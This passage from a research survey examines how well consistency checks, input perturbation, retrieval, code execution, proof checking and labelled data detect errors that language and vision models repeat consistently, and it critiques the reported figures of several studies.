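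The paper's most striking result is that rewording questions about prime numbers raised AUROC from 0.659 to 0.994. This result is less informative because every number in the set was prime, so the right answer was always "yes". A model that answered "yes" to every reworded question would have scored perfectly without being able to recognise a prime. A set of questions about American senators had the same flaw, since the right answer was always "no". On that set, adding Guanaco reduced the share of wrong answers caught from 97% to 86%, because Guanaco often declined to answer.

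*SAC3* didn't report results for consistent errors alone. Later work gives more reason for caution about rewording than about second models. In the 2026 study of financial questions, most wrong answers survived rewording, but Tan and colleagues improved the detection of consistent errors by adding a second model. Rewording also causes false alarms when a model answers a question correctly in its original form but wrongly when it is paraphrased, which is the subject of *Hallucination-R1* (2026).

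### A theory of which errors pass

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, worked out which stable errors a given set of tests will miss. Let a be the right answer, e(a) the answer the model gives, and φ(a) the right answer after the change. The model answers the changed question with e(φ(a)), while its original answer implies φ(e(a)). An error therefore passes exactly when

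e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a))

In other words, it makes no difference whether the mistake or the change comes first. Several results follow:

- Rewording leaves the right answer alone, so φ(a) = a and every stable error passes. Adding rewording tests to a set of known-change tests doesn't help to catch stable errors.
- Each extra known-change test can only shrink the set of errors that pass them all.
- Two tests are enough for errors of the form αa + β. Multiplying the data by c produces a mismatch of β(1 − c), and adding δ produces a mismatch of δ(α − 1). Both are zero only if β = 0 and α = 1, which means there is no error.
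- Swapping two labels cannot expose a model that always confuses those two labels. If A is the tallest bar, the model says B. After the swap B is the tallest, and the model says A, just as its original answer implies.

Rotating the labels, so that each moves along by one place, works better than swapping two of them. There are 720 ways to match six labels to six bars. Of these, 48 pass the swap check and only 6 pass the rotation check, including the correct matching in both cases. In a test on 150 charts with six labels, rotation flagged 66 charts and swapping flagged 8.

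Khanbayov and Kurban present this eightfold gain as a close match to the predicted ratio of 48 to 6. But the gain is in errors caught, while the predicted ratio is for errors missed. The two methods missed 84 and 142 charts, a ratio of only 1.7. The numerical match is a coincidence, though rotation seems to be the better test.

The theory also assumes that the model makes the same mistake before and after the change, and that the mistake depends only on the right answer. Reading the neighbouring bar breaks the second assumption, which is why that error could pass both numerical tests.

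### The chart experiment

To test the theory, Khanbayov and Kurban generated 900 charts and questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images. They redrew each chart in eight other styles and created up to three versions with changes to the data, labels or axis. Numerical answers had to be within 5% of the expected value, which weakens the guarantee because a model that reads every value 2% too high would pass.

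The model was wrong on about 273 questions. On 97 of these, its answers to the redrawn charts had an agreement score of at least 0.75, so a check based on redrawing would have trusted them. The changes exposed these 97 errors at very different rates:

| Change to the chart | Errors flagged |
|---|---|
| Multiply the values | 57 of 64 |
| Add a constant | 48 of 64 |
| Delete the tallest bar | 4 of 24 |
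| Swap two labels | 2 of 31 |
| Change the axis range (right answer unchanged) | 13 of 97 |

The numerical changes did much better than the rest, as the theory predicts. Label swaps were less consistently weak across models, and flagged 52.5% of such errors with another model, InternVL2-8B.

Khanbayov and Kurban then compared detectors at thresholds that flagged 14% of correct answers as errors. The combined tests caught 54% of the 97 errors, and token probability caught 26%. Self-agreement caught 23% and semantic entropy 26%, but they tested these two on only 39 of the errors. A method that varied both the chart's style and the question's wording caught none of the 10 errors they tried it on.

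The size of this advantage is uncertain. An appendix gives a false-alarm rate of 4%, not 14%, for the same threshold on two of the three batches of charts. Both figures can be right only if the rate on the remaining batch was about 34%. The tests also caught all 37 errors in pie charts but only 14 of the 60 in other types of chart. Across all types, 28 of the 97 errors passed every test.

The researchers acknowledge a circularity in how they chose the 97 errors. They picked errors that survived redrawing, so a redrawing check was bound to catch none of them, and a change of axis range was bound to do badly. They therefore sorted another 200 wrong answers by hand, whether or not those answers were stable. The tests caught 92% of the numerical errors and 30% of the label errors. This second sample avoids the circularity, but it includes unstable errors, which can fail the tests simply because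 the model's answers vary. The sorting also doesn't confirm the theory's account of numerical errors, since any single wrong number equals the right number plus some constant.

### When disturbing the input adds information

A perturbation test is worth running only if it reveals something the original output doesn't. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) studied this for image classifiers. They made six mild changes to each image, such as rotating it by two degrees or blurring it slightly, and measured how stable the predicted label and its probability were. In their main comparison, this stability score detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the classifier's top probability on the unchanged image.

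A short proof helps to explain why. A classifier gives each class a raw score and picks the highest. The margin is its lead over the runner-up. A change to the image can alter the label only if

margin ≤ √2 × size of the shift in raw scores

where the size is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. If the leading score falls by 1 and the runner-up's rises by 1, the right-hand side is 2, so a prediction with a margin of 3 survives. The original output already shows the margin. Perturbation therefore adds information only if right and wrong predictions with the same original output shift by different amounts. On ordinary images they hardly did. Among predictions with similar margins, the size of the shift detected errors with an AUROC of 0.515.

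The two exceptions both involved inputs that had misled the classifier. Perturbation helped on images with added noise. It also separated normal images from ones altered to fool the classifier, with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the top probability. The gain on noisy images depended largely on having labelled images with the same corruption. Adding stability measures to confidence raised AUROC by 0.13 when Kalita and Singh fitted the combination on such images, but by only 0.009 when they fitted it on clean ones.

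By analogy, rewording should help when a particular phrasing misleads a language model, as it did with 3691, but not when the model has learned something false. The analogy is loose because many users can't see a language model's probabilities, so rewording may show them uncertainty that a single answer doesn't.

### Retrieved documents

Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 measure how well outside evidence works on consistent errors in particular, and most of those test retrieval. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds what it finds to the prompt. This can correct the model when it learned a fact wrongly or the fact changed after training. It can't help if the collection lacks the fact, and it can mislead the model if the passages are wrong or about something else.

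Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, separated high-confidence errors from the rest. They counted a wrong answer as a delusion if the model gave it a higher probability than it gave its right answers on average. Then they supplied 20 passages per question from TriviaQA:

| Model | Delusions, share of all answers | Other errors, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
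| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3% → 2.6% | 21.5% → 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% → 2.7% | 31.6% → 9.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.6% → 4.1% | 31.5% → 14.2% |

Retrieval removed about two thirds of the delusions, roughly the same proportion as for other errors. Under the most lenient voting rule, having other models vote on the answers removed 41% of Llama's delusions and 65% of its other errors. The retrieval result is encouraging, but trivia is unusually easy to look up, and a model wouldn't necessarily repeat a high-probability answer in every sample.

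A test on unanimous answers was less favourable. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang and colleagues found 746 medical exam questions on which all eight samples from their system agreed, and 100 of those answers were wrong. They had the model search for evidence against its answer and then answer again with that evidence. Across their tests, 14–26.5% of wrong unanimous answers changed, compared with 3.3–5.5% of right ones. If the rates were 20% and 4.5%, the check would flag 20 of the 100 wrong answers and 29 of the 646 right ones, and miss 80 errors. The model wrote the search queries and judged the results itself, so its misconception could affect both steps.

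A model can also ignore good evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models complete evidence with a confident but wrong hint, and they adopted the hint in 9.1% of cases. The rate was 5.9% on questions they answered correctly without the hint. A planted hint may be easier to overcome than something the model learned in training.

When the evidence is incomplete, the model may fill the gap from memory. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) found this when a system retrieved only one passage and that passage lacked the decisive fact. In such cases, a fluent, confident answer doesn't show that the passage supports it.

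Retrieval can even create a consistent error. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, Julka (2026) asked a retrieval system which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an Egyptian monument. The search led to the neighbouring temple of Ramesses II, and the system named him in all five samples instead of Seti I, the correct answer. Of the system's wrong answers, 42% were the same in all five samples, compared with 59% with a more conventional search method. Not all of these errors came from bad retrieval, since a model can also repeat a mistake when it has good passages.

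Julka's remedy is to check separately whether the samples agree, whether the passages support the answer, and whether the search found a relevant connection. Accepting only answers that passed all three checks raised accuracy from 69.7% to 91.9%, but just 7.7% of answers passed.

The decision to search shouldn't depend on the model's uncertainty. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a system that retrieves documents when the model seems unsure, and acknowledges that the system doesn't search when the model is confidently wrong. Similarly, according to *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), models produce invented references with lower entropy than real ones, so an entropy check is more likely to flag the real ones. Looking up every reference in a catalogue avoids this problem, but it can only confirm that a work exists, not that the work supports the claim.

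### Running code and checking proofs

Some answers can be checked by calculation. A short program can prove that 3691 is prime by dividing it by every whole number from 2 to 60 and finding a remainder each time. It can stop at 60 because 61 squared is greater than 3691. The proof holds even if a model repeatedly answers that 3691 is not prime.

Running a longer program shows only what it does on the inputs tried, and someone must know what it should do. Consistent errors are common in such programs. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested four models several times on each of 50 programming tasks. Llama 4 kept producing much the same wrong fix on 33 tasks, and GPT-5 did so on 19. On seven tasks, at least three of the models each repeated a wrong fix.

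Tests can repeat the mistake if a model writes them after seeing the code. If a model treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, its program will wrongly accept 1900, and its test may expect that result. A wrong test can also reject correct code. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests written after faulty code detected only 14% of faults, significantly fewer than tests written independently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. Neither study counted consistent errors separately, but both show why tests should be based on the specification or written by a person.

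A proof checker is a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. It covers all possible inputs instead of a few examples, and it rejects an invalid step however often the model repeats it. But it can't check whether the formal statement matches what the user meant. For example, a model asked to prove that a program sorts lists might always state the requirement as "the output is in increasing order", leaving out that the output must contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the checker will accept the proof. A checker can also reject a sound argument because the model left out a step or wrote it in the wrong form. Experiments on proof checking rarely separate repeated errors from varying ones, so there is little basis for estimating how many repeated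 errors in the formal statement go undetected.

### Labelled examples

Researchers can use a set of questions with known answers to measure how often a model's confident answers are wrong, and to train a detector for similar questions, as Cho and colleagues did with their probes. The set can't verify the answer to a new question.

A user can also use labelled answers to choose a score threshold with a statistical guarantee on the error rate above it. Suppose 200 labelled answers score above the threshold and 18 of them are wrong. If the true error rate were 15%, 18 or fewer errors would occur only about 1% of the time, so the user can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. The guarantee holds only if future questions resemble the labelled ones, and a user who tries many thresholds needs stronger evidence for each.

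Wang and colleagues applied this method to unanimous medical answers and accepted 55% of them. Of the accepted answers, 9.0% were wrong, compared with 13.4% of all unanimous answers. The method guaranteed only an error rate of at most 15%, which accepting every unanimous answer would also have met.

Knowing how common each answer is can correct some stable errors. Kalita and Singh's classifiers of retinal scans rarely recognised drusen, which are small deposits under the retina. Drusen images made up 8% of the training set but a quarter of the test set. The wrong predictions were as stable as any others. Adjusting the classifiers' scores for the true proportions raised the share of drusen images they recognised from 14% to 53%, without retraining.

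Labels can be wrong too. Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues updated 238 of TruthfulQA's 817 entries, mostly to add correct answers that the key lacked. One question asks which cities get more rain than Seattle. The original key listed cities such as Miami and New Orleans but not Dallas, so a model that correctly named Dallas in every sample could have been marked consistently wrong.
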